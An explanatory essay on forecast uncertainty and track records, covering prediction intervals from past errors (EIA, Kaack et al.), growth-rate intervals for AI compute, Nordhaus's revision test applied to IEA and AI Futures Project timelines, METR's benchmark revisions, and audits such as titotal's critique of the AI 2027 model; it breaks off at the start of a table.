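Varying the inputs over wide ranges shows a forecaster which input matters most, but not how likely the outcome is to fall within a given range. Expressing that likelihood requires a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are sound, about nine in ten outcomes will fall inside them.

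### Why high and low cases are not prediction intervals

Besides its reference case, the EIA publishes cases with higher and lower economic growth, oil prices, and oil and gas supply. It attaches no probability to these cases, though readers naturally take the range between the highest and lowest as where the outcome will probably fall. The EIA found that US natural gas production sometimes exceeded even the high-supply case. Without a stated probability, it is hard to say how bad a miss this was, because outcomes should fall outside a 50% interval half the time but outside a 95% interval only one time in twenty.

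In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) compared the outcomes for 18 quantities with the cases in the outlooks of 2003 to 2014. On average, only 13.7% of outcomes fell between the lowest and highest values that the cases gave for that year.

The range is so narrow partly because the EIA usually changes only one or a few assumptions in each side case. Suppose a projection depends on four unrelated assumptions, and a typical error in any one of them moves the result by 10%. A side case that changes one assumption by that much differs from the central case by 10%, but a typical error from all four together is 20% (10% × √4). The width of the range also changes a lot between editions, partly because the EIA publishes more cases in some years than in others, and the number of cases has little to do with how uncertain the future is.

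Kaack and colleagues acknowledge that the EIA never designed its cases to contain a set share of outcomes. They recommend publishing prediction intervals alongside the cases, which still show how the results depend on the assumptions.

### Building an interval from old errors

Any forecaster who has kept past forecasts can use the errors in them to set uncertainty ranges. Weather forecasters do this to draw the cone around a hurricane's expected path.

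1. Calculate the error of every past projection as a share of the outcome, keeping the sign, and group the errors by horizon.
2. For each horizon, calculate the standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely the errors scatter around their average.
3. Centre a normal distribution (a bell curve) with that standard deviation on the new projection.
4. Read off the interval. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the interval runs from projection ÷ (1 + 1.645*s*) to projection ÷ (1 − 1.645*s*).

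For prices, the forecaster uses natural-log errors instead. The interval then runs from the projection divided by e^(1.645*s*) to the projection multiplied by it.

Kaack and colleagues compared this method with three others. They set the ranges using the record up to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014, with outcomes up to 2015. They left out the 2009 outlook because the EIA updated only its reference case that year.

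| Centre of the range | Shape and width of the range | Quantities for which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| The projection | Normal, with the spread of past errors | 9 |
| The projection | The past errors themselves, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| The projection | Normal, with the spread of past changes in the quantity itself | 3 |
| The projection, corrected for past bias | The past errors themselves | 2 |

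To rank the methods, they needed a score that rewards a range for being narrow as well as for containing the outcome. They used the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = average of |*X* − outcome| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X*′|

Here *X* and *X*′ are two independent random draws from the forecast distribution. Suppose the outcome is 100 and three forecasts all have an average of 110, so they differ only in how they treat uncertainty. A forecast of exactly 110 scores 10, the ordinary absolute error. A forecast that gives equal chances to 100 and 120 scores 10 − 5 = 5, which is better. A forecast that gives equal chances to 60 and 160 scores 50 − 25 = 25, because its range is much too wide.

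For each of the 18 quantities, the best of the four methods scored significantly better than the EIA's range of cases. Kaack and colleagues also tried a generous reading of that range, in which the case furthest from the central one is only one standard deviation away. The best method still scored clearly better for every quantity except petroleum consumption.

Correcting the projection for past bias usually made it worse, and helped only for coal production and household energy use. This fits the EIA's wider record, in which the bias for total energy changed direction between periods.

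### When the future is unlike the record

The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Kaack and colleagues had little data with which to test this, only 11 test errors at the shortest horizons and five at nine years. They also published standard deviations to go with the 2016 outlook, and the EIA later published that outlook's errors up to 2021, which allows a further test:

| Year | Electricity sales: error | Electricity sales: past spread | Coal production: error | Coal production: past spread |
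|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | +2.3% | 2.3% | +9.1% | 5.4% |
| 2019 | +2.2% | 3.7% | +23.4% | 6.8% |
| 2020 | +3.3% | 4.4% | +61.4% | 8.1% |
| 2021 | +1.8% | 5.1% | +46.4% | 9.2% |

The intervals for electricity sales held up well, even through the pandemic, but those for coal failed. The 2020 coal error was more than seven standard deviations, which should practically never happen if errors follow a normal distribution. US coal production had been fairly steady for most of the record, so the earlier errors reflected nothing like the collapse that followed. By 2022, the EIA's figure for the spread of coal production errors at that horizon was 17.9%, more than double the 2016 figure.

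### The EIA's table and its trap

Kaack and colleagues had urged the EIA to publish the standard deviation of its errors, and in 2022 it did. For total energy consumption, the standard deviation was 0.9% in the first year of an outlook and 8.0% ten years later. A ten-year projection of 100 quadrillion British thermal units therefore has a 90% interval of about 88 to 115 quadrillion. For the inflation-adjusted price of natural gas, the standard deviation at ten years was 0.66 in natural logs, so the 90% interval runs from about a third of the projected price to three times that price. For a projected price of $4, the interval is about $1.35 to $12.

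The interval for total energy is wider than the full range of consumption over about the past thirty years, 88 to 99 quadrillion. The method bases the interval on the EIA's past errors, which can be larger than the variation in the quantity itself. Kaack and colleagues found that repeating the latest value beat the EIA's projections for 10 of the 18 quantities, so a forecaster using that rule might have been able to give narrower ranges.

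The table's figures for solar generation are dangerous to use because they understate long-range uncertainty. The spread is 0.142 in the first year of an outlook and only 0.002 fourteen years later, but only two editions were old enough to supply an error at that horizon. The EIA's 2007 outlook was 97.4% too low for 2020, and its 2008 outlook was 97.2% too low for 2021. A standard deviation measures the scatter of errors around their own average, so two nearly identical errors produce a tiny one even when both are large. Applying the method would put a 90% interval of ±0.3% around a solar projection at that horizon, even though both past projections were too low by a factor of more than 35.

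Solar is an extreme case, but nuclear generation has the same problem. Its spread at fourteen years is 0.002, even though both projections were about 12% too high. Errors normally grow with the horizon, so a shrinking spread is a reason to check how many editions it is based on.

The remedy is to measure the errors' distance from zero instead of from their average:

root-mean-square error = √(average error² + standard deviation²)

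(The standard deviation here divides by the number of errors, not by one less.) For solar at fourteen years this gives 97%. Fast-growing quantities like solar also need log errors, and in natural logs the root-mean-square error is 3.6, or a factor of about 38. Including the bias in the width lets the forecaster account for past misses without moving the projection or assuming that the next miss will be in the same direction.

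Two errors are still a very weak basis for a range, and the editions of 2007 and 2008 shared most of their assumptions.

### A formula for quantities that grow many-fold

A forecaster can estimate the uncertainty range for a fast-growing quantity from how much its growth rate has varied in the past. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) shows how to do this for technologies whose costs fall by a roughly steady percentage each year, and the same mathematics applies to growth.

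In the simplest version of their model, the natural logarithm of the quantity changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The forecaster takes the average change over the last *m* years and extends it for *t* years. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons:

- Every future year brings a new shock. The variances of independent shocks add up, so after *t* years they contribute *K*²*t*.
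- The average of *m* past changes is only an estimate of the true trend, with a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecaster multiplies the estimate by *t*, which multiplies its variance by *t*², so this contributes *K*²*t*²/*m*.

Together they give:

variance of the log error = *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The shocks matter more than the uncertain trend until the forecast horizon *t* exceeds the *m* years of past data. For someone who projects ten years ahead from five years of data, the main risk is therefore using the wrong growth rate.

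With illustrative values for AI compute of *K* = 0.5, *m* = 8 and *t* = 5, the variance is 0.25 × (5 + 25/8) = 2.03, and the standard deviation is 1.43. Multiplying by 1.645 gives 2.34, and e^2.34 is about 10, so the 90% interval runs from a tenth of the projection to ten times it. If compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the forecaster would project 98-fold growth over five years, with an interval from about 9-fold to about 1,000-fold. That interval corresponds to average growth of between 1.6-fold and 4-fold a year, which many people would find reasonable, even though the five-year range sounds too wide to be useful.

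### Choosing *K* for AI compute

The width of the uncertainty range depends heavily on *K*. Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power of AI chips sold covers only the time since 2024. That is too short to estimate *K* directly, so a forecaster has to use a value from elsewhere. Among the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, *K* was 0.24 for the cost of transistors and 0.38 for the cost of DRAM, a common type of memory chip.

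These values may be too low for AI compute, because the technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is 0.92 in natural logs, for which one curve gives a *K* of 0.48 and the other 0.72. With *m* = 8 and *t* = 5, the options compare like this:

| Source of *K* | *K* | 90% interval, each way |
|---|---|---|
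| Cost of transistors | 0.24 | 3-fold |
| Cost of DRAM | 0.38 | 6-fold |
| Current growth in AI chip sales, power-law curve | 0.48 | 9-fold |
| Current growth in AI chip sales, straight line | 0.72 | 29-fold |

The last two rows extrapolate somewhat beyond the evidence. The curves describe falling costs, not rising sales, and the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, improved by only 0.84 a year in logs. Its *K* was 0.83, which suggests the higher estimate is at least possible.

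The table also assumes eight years of data. For a *K* of 0.5, having only two years of growth data widens the interval from 10-fold to 31-fold, because the trend is so uncertain. A longer series can narrow the interval, but only if the older years belong to the same trend.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats *K* as known. A forecaster who estimates it from the same eight years should replace the normal distribution with Student's *t*, whose fatter tails allow for the uncertainty in *K*. This widens the illustrative 10-fold interval to 15-fold.

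A more important assumption is that each year's shock is independent of the last. If one unusually fast year tends to follow another, the shocks add up instead of partly cancelling. Farmer and Lafond allow for this with a parameter θ, which is zero when the shocks are independent, and found that a value of 0.63 best matched the errors in their data. With that value, the 10-fold interval becomes 21-fold, even before allowing for the uncertainty in *K*. Growth in AI compute could well be correlated from year to year, since companies commit to data centres years in advance and an investment boom can last several years.

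They got this value from a test on past data much like the one for Wright's law, fitting each trend to five yearly changes in the costs of 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the version with independent shocks underestimated the average squared error by about a factor of two, while the correlated version fitted well. However, Farmer and Lafond found a weaker correlation when they measured it directly in the cost records, with an average θ of about 0.25, so the 0.63 may partly reflect something other than correlation.

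The test may also overstate the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including those of nuclear power. A forecaster working partway through that period could not have known which technologies to drop. Even among the remaining 53, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast over long horizons.

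The formula also assumes that the true trend stays the same. The cost data contained breaks in the trend, and the test errors reflect them, but a limit on electricity or money could slow the growth of AI compute more abruptly than anything in the record of transistor prices. A forecaster who expects such a limit should say so and extend the range downward.

Even after these allowances, the method can give useful probabilities. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of solar panel prices, up to 2013, to forecast that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

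### What forecasters with few errors can do

Most AI forecasters have too few past errors to calculate a spread for each horizon. When the record is short, Kaack and colleagues suggest using the variability of the quantity itself, which requires a history of outcomes but no old forecasts. This method, in the third row of their comparison, was the best or second-best for 11 of the 18 quantities, and its scores were often close to those of the method based on past errors.

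A forecaster can also pool errors from different series. Errors tend to be larger in volatile series and at long horizons, so the forecaster first divides each log error by *K*√(*t* + *t*²/*m*). If the model is right, the scaled errors should all follow the same distribution, and five errors from each of twenty technologies can be as informative as a hundred from one. Pooling adds much less information when the series share causes. For example, chip sales, training compute and data-centre spending would probably all fall short of forecasts if investors lost interest in AI.

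Different methods can share errors too. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extended a trend over time with forecasts based on Wright's law. In the vast majority of cases, the two missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. So if two models of AI progress extend similar trends, their agreement is little reason to narrow the uncertainty range.

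Backtesting applies today's method to past data to estimate the errors it would have made, even if nobody used it to forecast at the time. Ten years of data and a five-year trend produce ten backtested forecasts, but these cover only four outcome years, so they contain less information than ten independent tests. Forecasters should choose the method before looking at the results and report every version they tried.

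Finally, forecasters should publish how often their past intervals contained the outcome, separately for each horizon. *Forecasting the daily demand for emergency medical ambulances in England and Wales* is a good example from another field. Its 80% intervals contained 84.7% of outcomes and its 95% intervals contained 96.5%, so both were slightly too wide. The results hardly changed between one week and twelve weeks ahead.

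An AI forecaster will have far fewer results. If only seven of ten outcomes fall within independent 90% intervals, the forecaster is probably overconfident, but well-calibrated intervals would contain seven or fewer about 7% of the time. Even a perfect score is weak evidence of calibration, since intervals with only an 80% chance of containing each outcome would contain all ten about one time in nine. The forecaster should therefore publish the counts along with the percentages. The widths also matter, because wide enough intervals would contain every outcome.

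## Publishing revisions

Ten results are weak evidence about a forecaster's calibration, and someone forecasting 2035 has none yet. Other people can audit the forecaster's revisions much sooner, once two editions have been published. A *revision* is the change between editions in the value forecast for the same date.

### Nordhaus's test

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. Nobody can check that in full. But every forecaster certainly knows his or her own past forecasts, and if a forecaster has used those properly, one revision should be no help in predicting the next:

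correlation between one revision and the next = 0

Suppose a forecaster raised its figure for 2030 from 100 to 110 this year and, judging by its past revisions, will probably raise it to 120 next year. It already has good reason to expect about 120, so it should publish that now. A forecaster whose revisions keep going in the same direction is using new information too slowly, while one whose increases tend to be followed by cuts is overreacting to it.

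The test extends to the outcome once it arrives, because the revisions and the last error add up to the whole miss:

outcome − first forecast = sum of revisions + (outcome − last forecast)

The error in the final forecast should also be unrelated to the earlier revisions. A forecaster who has raised a number three times and still ends up too low was probably revising too slowly throughout.

Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of them. Efficient forecasters would have shown a positive correlation in about half. A single pair of revisions can't show that a forecaster is inefficient, however, because an efficient forecaster's second revision will go the same way as the first about half the time.

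### The IEA's renewables forecasts

The forecasts in the IEA's annual renewables report suit this test. Carbon Brief compared what three editions expected for the same five years:

| Edition | Renewable capacity added, 2022–2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 GW | – |
| 2021 | 1,496 GW | +404 GW (37%) |
| 2022 | 1,920 GW | +424 GW (28%) |

The forecast had grown 76% in two years. The 2022 edition also gave a total of 2,383 GW, but that includes 2027, which the previous edition's total of 1,496 GW does not. Comparing the two totals gives a 59% increase, about twice the real revision.

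The IEA reasonably attributed the second increase to high fossil fuel prices and the new policies that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which it could hardly have anticipated in the 2021 edition. The agency raised its forecast by 30% for the EU, and by 35% for China after a new five-year plan. But the invasion doesn't explain the first increase, which came before it, or why the 2022 forecast was still much too low after what the IEA called its "largest ever upward revision". Solar alone will have added roughly 1,770 GW in the last three of the five years, nearly as much as the IEA had forecast in 2022 for all renewables over all five.

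The two revisions and the final error were all in the same direction. That would happen to an efficient forecaster by chance one time in four, so the long solar record is stronger evidence against the IEA than these three numbers are.

The run of increases has since ended, as the 5% cut in October 2025 showed. The IEA's last two solar forecasts are both about 3,600 GW, but they can't be compared directly because one covers 2025–2030 and the other 2026–2031. Subtracting the nearly 600 GW for 2025 from the older forecast leaves about 3,000 GW for 2026–2030. If the IEA's figure for 2031 is close to its 632 GW for 2030, the newer forecast has slightly under 3,000 GW for the same five years. The revision is close to zero and may be slightly negative. Adding a third to every IEA forecast, as the earlier editions might have taught readers to do, would now give a figure far too high for 2026.

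### What a revision log should state

Forecasters revise for four different reasons, and an outsider usually can't tell which one applies. A log needs the old value, the new value and the date of the change in every case, plus the following:

| Reason | What the log should also state |
|---|---|
| New data | What arrived, and how far it moves the forecast under the old method |
| Changed method | The results of both methods on the same data |
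| Changed definition | The old and new wording, and the value under each |
| Corrected mistake | What was wrong, since when, and which published values it affected |

The EIA's projections of US renewable power have changed for several of these reasons. New data showed falling costs and higher output per installation. The EIA also changed how it converts renewable generation into British thermal units, a redefinition that alters the figures even when no capacity is added or retired.

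The tax credits that Congress kept extending are a harder case. Each extension led to a revision, and after two or three of them a reader could guess the direction of the next. Such predictable revisions would be a fault in a forecast, but a current-law projection is supposed to leave out extensions until they are enacted. The log should therefore mark these revisions as changes in the law, and an auditor should exclude them from Nordhaus's test.

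METR (2026) gives a good example of a corrected mistake. In March it explained that it had fixed an error in its use of regularization, a statistical technique that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The fix cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. If time horizons double every 131 days, a 20% cut equals only about six weeks of progress, but a reader who saw the numbers fall without the explanation might have thought that the models had got worse.

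### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has published an unusually full history of its revisions. The table gives its median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from the group's clarification. The April dates follow from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

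| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the group's model; evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down; another researcher's arguments |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
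| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding; METR's new task set |

The forecast dates moved later largely because the method changed, rather than because AI had fallen short of forecasters' expectations. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes more of that shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research than to new evidence.

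The April revision relied more on evidence. The group added results for three new AI models and cut its estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the coding tasks he thought an AI would need to handle to automate coding, from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. That last change was a judgement, so a log should list it separately.

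By then the group was mainly forecasting an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The December post had put Lifland's median at mid-2032, so the size of his revision depends on which post the auditor uses. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, gives November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland.

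All four reasons for a revision appear in that August update. The AI Futures Project had new data, including another comparison of real progress with *AI 2027*. It added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. It corrected an approximation that would have made its dates too early. It also changed the definition by assuming no deliberate slowdown, which only some of the authors had assumed before. Leaving out possible slowdowns can only make a date earlier, so part of the August revision may not reflect any change of mind about the technology.

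The group found it encouraging that all its methods gave similar dates. But it conceded that its members might have chosen their inputs with their existing views in mind, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version before setting some of the inputs.

The dates moved again in November, when every author thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their model puts full automation of coding before that milestone, so Lifland must have moved his coding date earlier by at least two years in the space of three months.

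### Testing the AI dates

These dates have moved both earlier and later since April 2025, so the forecasters weren't simply moving gradually towards an answer they could already see. But successive changes tended to go in the same direction. Kokotajlo's AGI median changed ten times between 2018 and August 2026, if we accept a reader's report, in a comment under the AI Futures Project's August update, that it last moved to November 2028. Seven of the nine changes after the first went in the same direction as the one before. If each direction were decided by a coin flip, at least seven would do so about 9% of the time. For Lifland, the count from 2021 to April 2026 is six of eight, and the probability of at least six is about 14%.

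That is mild evidence of slow updating. The two forecasters influence each other, so their records are not independent, and some of the early dates are reconstructions. Lifland's first five changes look most like the pattern Nordhaus found. The date moved earlier each time, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Lifland admits having "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks before the first change. However, someone who noticed the pattern in April 2025 and forecast 2028 because they expected it to continue would have seen Lifland move to 2033 three months later.

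Forecasters also have a good reason to move dates later for events that haven't happened yet. If something has a constant 20% chance of happening each year, the median is about three years away. If a year passes without it, the median is still about three years away, so an efficient forecaster moves the date a year later. This makes it slightly less suspicious that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later in 2025, and more informative that they moved them earlier in 2026.

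A better quantity to test is the probability that the event happens by a fixed date. It will also fall during quiet years, but it jumps to 100% if the event occurs, and for an efficient forecaster the expected change is zero. It can also move differently from the median. The same reader noticed that Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%, and that the most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, even though the median was earlier than in April.

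### When the measurements change

An additional problem for AI forecasters is that the people who measure AI progress revise their past measurements. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original set of 170 tasks with one of 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, altered 53 and switched to different testing software. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

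The 50% time horizons of models that had not themselves changed went up or down, some by more than half:

| Model | Old value | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old values and 59 times as long on the new ones. Someone who took GPT-4's value from an old article and GPT-5's from the new table would get a ratio of 25, which is wrong for either set of tasks.

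The estimated growth rate also changed, from a doubling of the horizon every 165 days since 2023 on the old tasks to every 131 days on the new ones. Over two years, the old rate gives 21-fold growth and the new rate 48-fold. In April, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier and listed the new task set among its reasons, so part of that revision came from a change in measurement rather than in AI.

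METR's documentation is close to what a revision log should contain. METR ran some models on the old tasks with the new software, and others on the new tasks with the old software, so readers can separate the effects of the two changes. For o3, changing the software first lowers the horizon from 94 minutes to 78, and changing the tasks then raises it to 121, so the software accounts for −16 minutes and the tasks for +43. Changing the tasks first raises the horizon to 116, and changing the software then raises it to 121, so the tasks account for +22 and the software for +5. The total is 27 minutes either way, but the split depends on the order, and some of the difference is noise. A log should therefore state which order was used.

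The old values are also still needed because METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others are no longer publicly available, and early ones like GPT-2 have only the old value. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still lists the original series alongside the new one, with the code and raw data.

Past scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index can change even if nobody alters a task. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI adapted the method from educational testing. It estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so, as Epoch AI explains, a model's score can change when results for other models come in.

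On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI also changed the statistics behind the index to a Bayesian model. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Such a change can shift every past score. In an invented example, a model that is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 160. If a new method widens the gap between those two reference models by 25% but leaves the newer model's lead over GPT-5 unchanged, its score falls to 158. The AI Futures Project, which uses the index in its own model, estimated in August that the index was growing by 15 points a year. At that rate, two points equal about seven weeks of progress. A forecaster who predicted a score of 160 needs the old series, or a conversion to it, to check the prediction.

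### Whether frequent revision is a bad sign

A forecast should change with the evidence, and one that stayed fixed through 2026 would have ignored a great deal of it. People who change their forecast every few months don't know the answer, as critics often object, but that alone is no reason to disregard them. Readers should worry if they can predict how a forecast will be revised next.

Readers can also check whether a forecaster moves too much. An efficient forecaster's changes in probability are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and by the time the event is settled:

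average total of squared changes = *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 30%, the total should average 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. A swing from 30% to 60% adds 0.09 to the total, and so does the swing back. Three such swings add up to 0.27, which is above the average. A single forecast can exceed the average through bad luck, but a forecaster whose totals are too high across many questions is reacting to noise.

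Large moves should also be rare. A probability of 10% should climb to 50% at most one time in five, because otherwise the event would happen more than 10% of the time. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027. Eleven months later, he thought an even harder milestone would probably arrive by the end of 2027. The comparison is rough because the dates differ by six months and the later forecast assumes no slowdown. It suggests that either the year was surprising or the first estimate was too low, but one case isn't enough to tell which.

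A forecaster could pass Nordhaus's test on revisions by never making any, because the test detects slow updating only among forecasters who revise. A failure to update at all can be detected only by comparing the forecast with outcomes.

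## Choosing who checks the record

Comparing forecasts with outcomes involves many small decisions, such as which forecasts to include and what counts as close enough, so it matters who does the comparison. Forecasters know their own models best, but they have the most to lose from a bad result. Outside scholars have less at stake but usually see only what the forecaster published. A third option is auditors, and for almost two decades US law required a team of them to review the EIA every year.

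### The Professional Audit Review Team

Congress created the Professional Audit Review Team in August 1976, in the same law that set up the EIA's predecessor, because it lacked confidence in the energy figures it was getting. The law that founded the EIA a year later extended the audit to the new agency. The team's *Activities of the Energy Information Administration* (1979) describes how its members were chosen. The head of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, chose the chairman. The Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Council of Economic Advisers each chose one member.

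In its first report, in December 1977, the team found that the EIA's predecessor had in effect worked for the energy planners in the president's office. For the 1979 report, the team's staff worked in the EIA's offices, read the agency's files and checked a sample of the analyses that officials and others had requested. They found no sign of political influence. An outside scholar could hardly have established this, because a published number that someone changed for political reasons looks just like an honest mistake.

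The auditors had less success in getting the EIA to act. They had concluded in 1977 that nobody knew how accurate most energy data were, which is a problem for any track record that scores forecasts against those data. The EIA hired three contractors to check 14 of its roughly 55 data systems, but the contractors had no experience of such work and no clear instructions. By February 1979 one contract had lapsed and the EIA had told a second contractor to stop before finishing its final reports. The auditors repeated their 1977 conclusion. They also wanted a standing panel of outside experts to review the models. The Energy Secretary rejected one proposal for such panels and the department's lawyers rejected another, so the EIA borrowed a temporary committee from the American Statistical Association.

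Later audits found similar weaknesses. The Professional Audit Review Team's *Performance Evaluation* (1986) reported that the number of quality checks at the EIA depended on how many staff were free, not on how many checks the data needed.

The team had also suggested in 1977 that the EIA regularly compare its models' predictions with actual data and publish the results. The EIA did not publish its first review of the *Annual Energy Outlook* until 1996. Congress had already abolished the team's mandate in December 1995.

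The Professional Audit Review Team's last report, *Performance Evaluation of the Energy Information Administration* (1996), relied heavily on a survey of readers. Of the 601 people on the mailing list for the outlook, 451 replied. About 80% of them were extremely or moderately confident in its data, and 70% used it for forecasting at least several times a year. The survey showed that the outlook had a good reputation, but it didn't test whether the forecasts were accurate. One respondent complained that "Past forecasts have been incorrect", which the auditors could have checked with a table of errors.

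### What a model assessment can establish

In 1979 the EIA was also paying for trial assessments of energy models at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Energy Laboratory, the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory and the National Bureau of Standards. These trials were meant to produce standard procedures for three kinds of test, which the Professional Audit Review Team defined:

- *Verification* checks the model's arithmetic, and whether its structure matches the system it represents.
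- *Sensitivity testing* varies the assumptions and data, as in the sensitivity analysis of Bio Anchors.
- *Validation* compares the model's predictions with what happened.

An assessor can verify a new model and test its sensitivity immediately, but must wait twenty years to validate a twenty-year projection. Verification can show that a model does what its documentation describes, and sensitivity testing can show which assumptions matter most, but neither can show that those assumptions are right. The climate models that set a minimum cost for solar power, for example, could have applied that minimum without any programming errors and still projected far too little solar.

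### titotal and the *AI 2027* model

A volunteer gave an AI forecast this kind of assessment. Kokotajlo and colleagues had reported that hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before publication, though some saw only parts of it. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* after reading the roughly 300 lines of code behind its forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that matches a leading company's best engineer at any coding task while being much faster and cheaper.

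One version of the model assumed that METR's time horizon would double in 4.5 months and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take a finite time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it starts. A Reddit user ran the full model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

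titotal found other problems by comparing the code with the published explanation and with past data:

- When run backwards, the model implied that AI tools had multiplied the speed of AI research by about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean they had slowed it down.
- The explanation described fitting a curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. The curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.
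- No version of the model had produced a widely shared graph of the forecast. Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough idea, then plotted some real simulations and agreed that it didn't represent them.

The critic, titotal, also made mistakes, such as accusing the forecasters of leaving the chosen dates out of their explanation. titotal later found the dates in a table and apologized for calling the explanation a falsehood. Lifland had checked a draft for errors, and titotal published the code for the new graphs. The blogger thezvi praised both steps in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

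Lifland and Kokotajlo's group later answered in full in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The group rejected most of the criticisms and argued that an imperfect model is better than intuition alone. It still defended accelerating growth in time horizons and said it would now give that possibility more weight. But it acknowledged several mistakes, including a bug that had caused most of the problems when the model was run backwards, a test the group hadn't done before publishing.

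The group paid $500 each to titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson. It fixed the problems they had found and made a few small improvements of its own. Together, these changes moved the model's median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Correcting the problems titotal had directly found accounted for nine of the 27 months.

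With Lifland's median settings, the group's replacement model of December 2025 put the arrival of the superhuman coder five years later than the original had. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller boost from AI tools before they fully automate coding, and the old bug explains part of that. Slower growth in computing power and staff, limits on computing power for experiments, and other changes to the settings each added about a year.

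These corrections improved the reasoning but may not have improved the forecast. By November 2026 the whole group thought that even the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The faulty model's date of August 2027 is now closer to their view than the corrected model's date. Finding errors in a model therefore doesn't show whether its forecast is too early or too late. The errors are still worth fixing, because a model that gets one date right by accident is unlikely to get the next one right.

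### Grading one's own predictions

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions. Each edition ends with about ten for the next twelve months, and the next edition marks each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, with a one-line reason. A partial hit got the direction right but failed a specific condition. The rules forbid editing a prediction's original wording or changing a verdict without disclosing it.

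From 2018 to 2025 the report made 69 predictions that it has since graded as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The report warns readers to be suspicious of the partial hits because its authors grade their own predictions.

Some of the full hits also deserve suspicion. These are four of the more generous verdicts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists every past prediction with its grade:

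| Prediction | Reason for the grade | Grade given | Grade under the stated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
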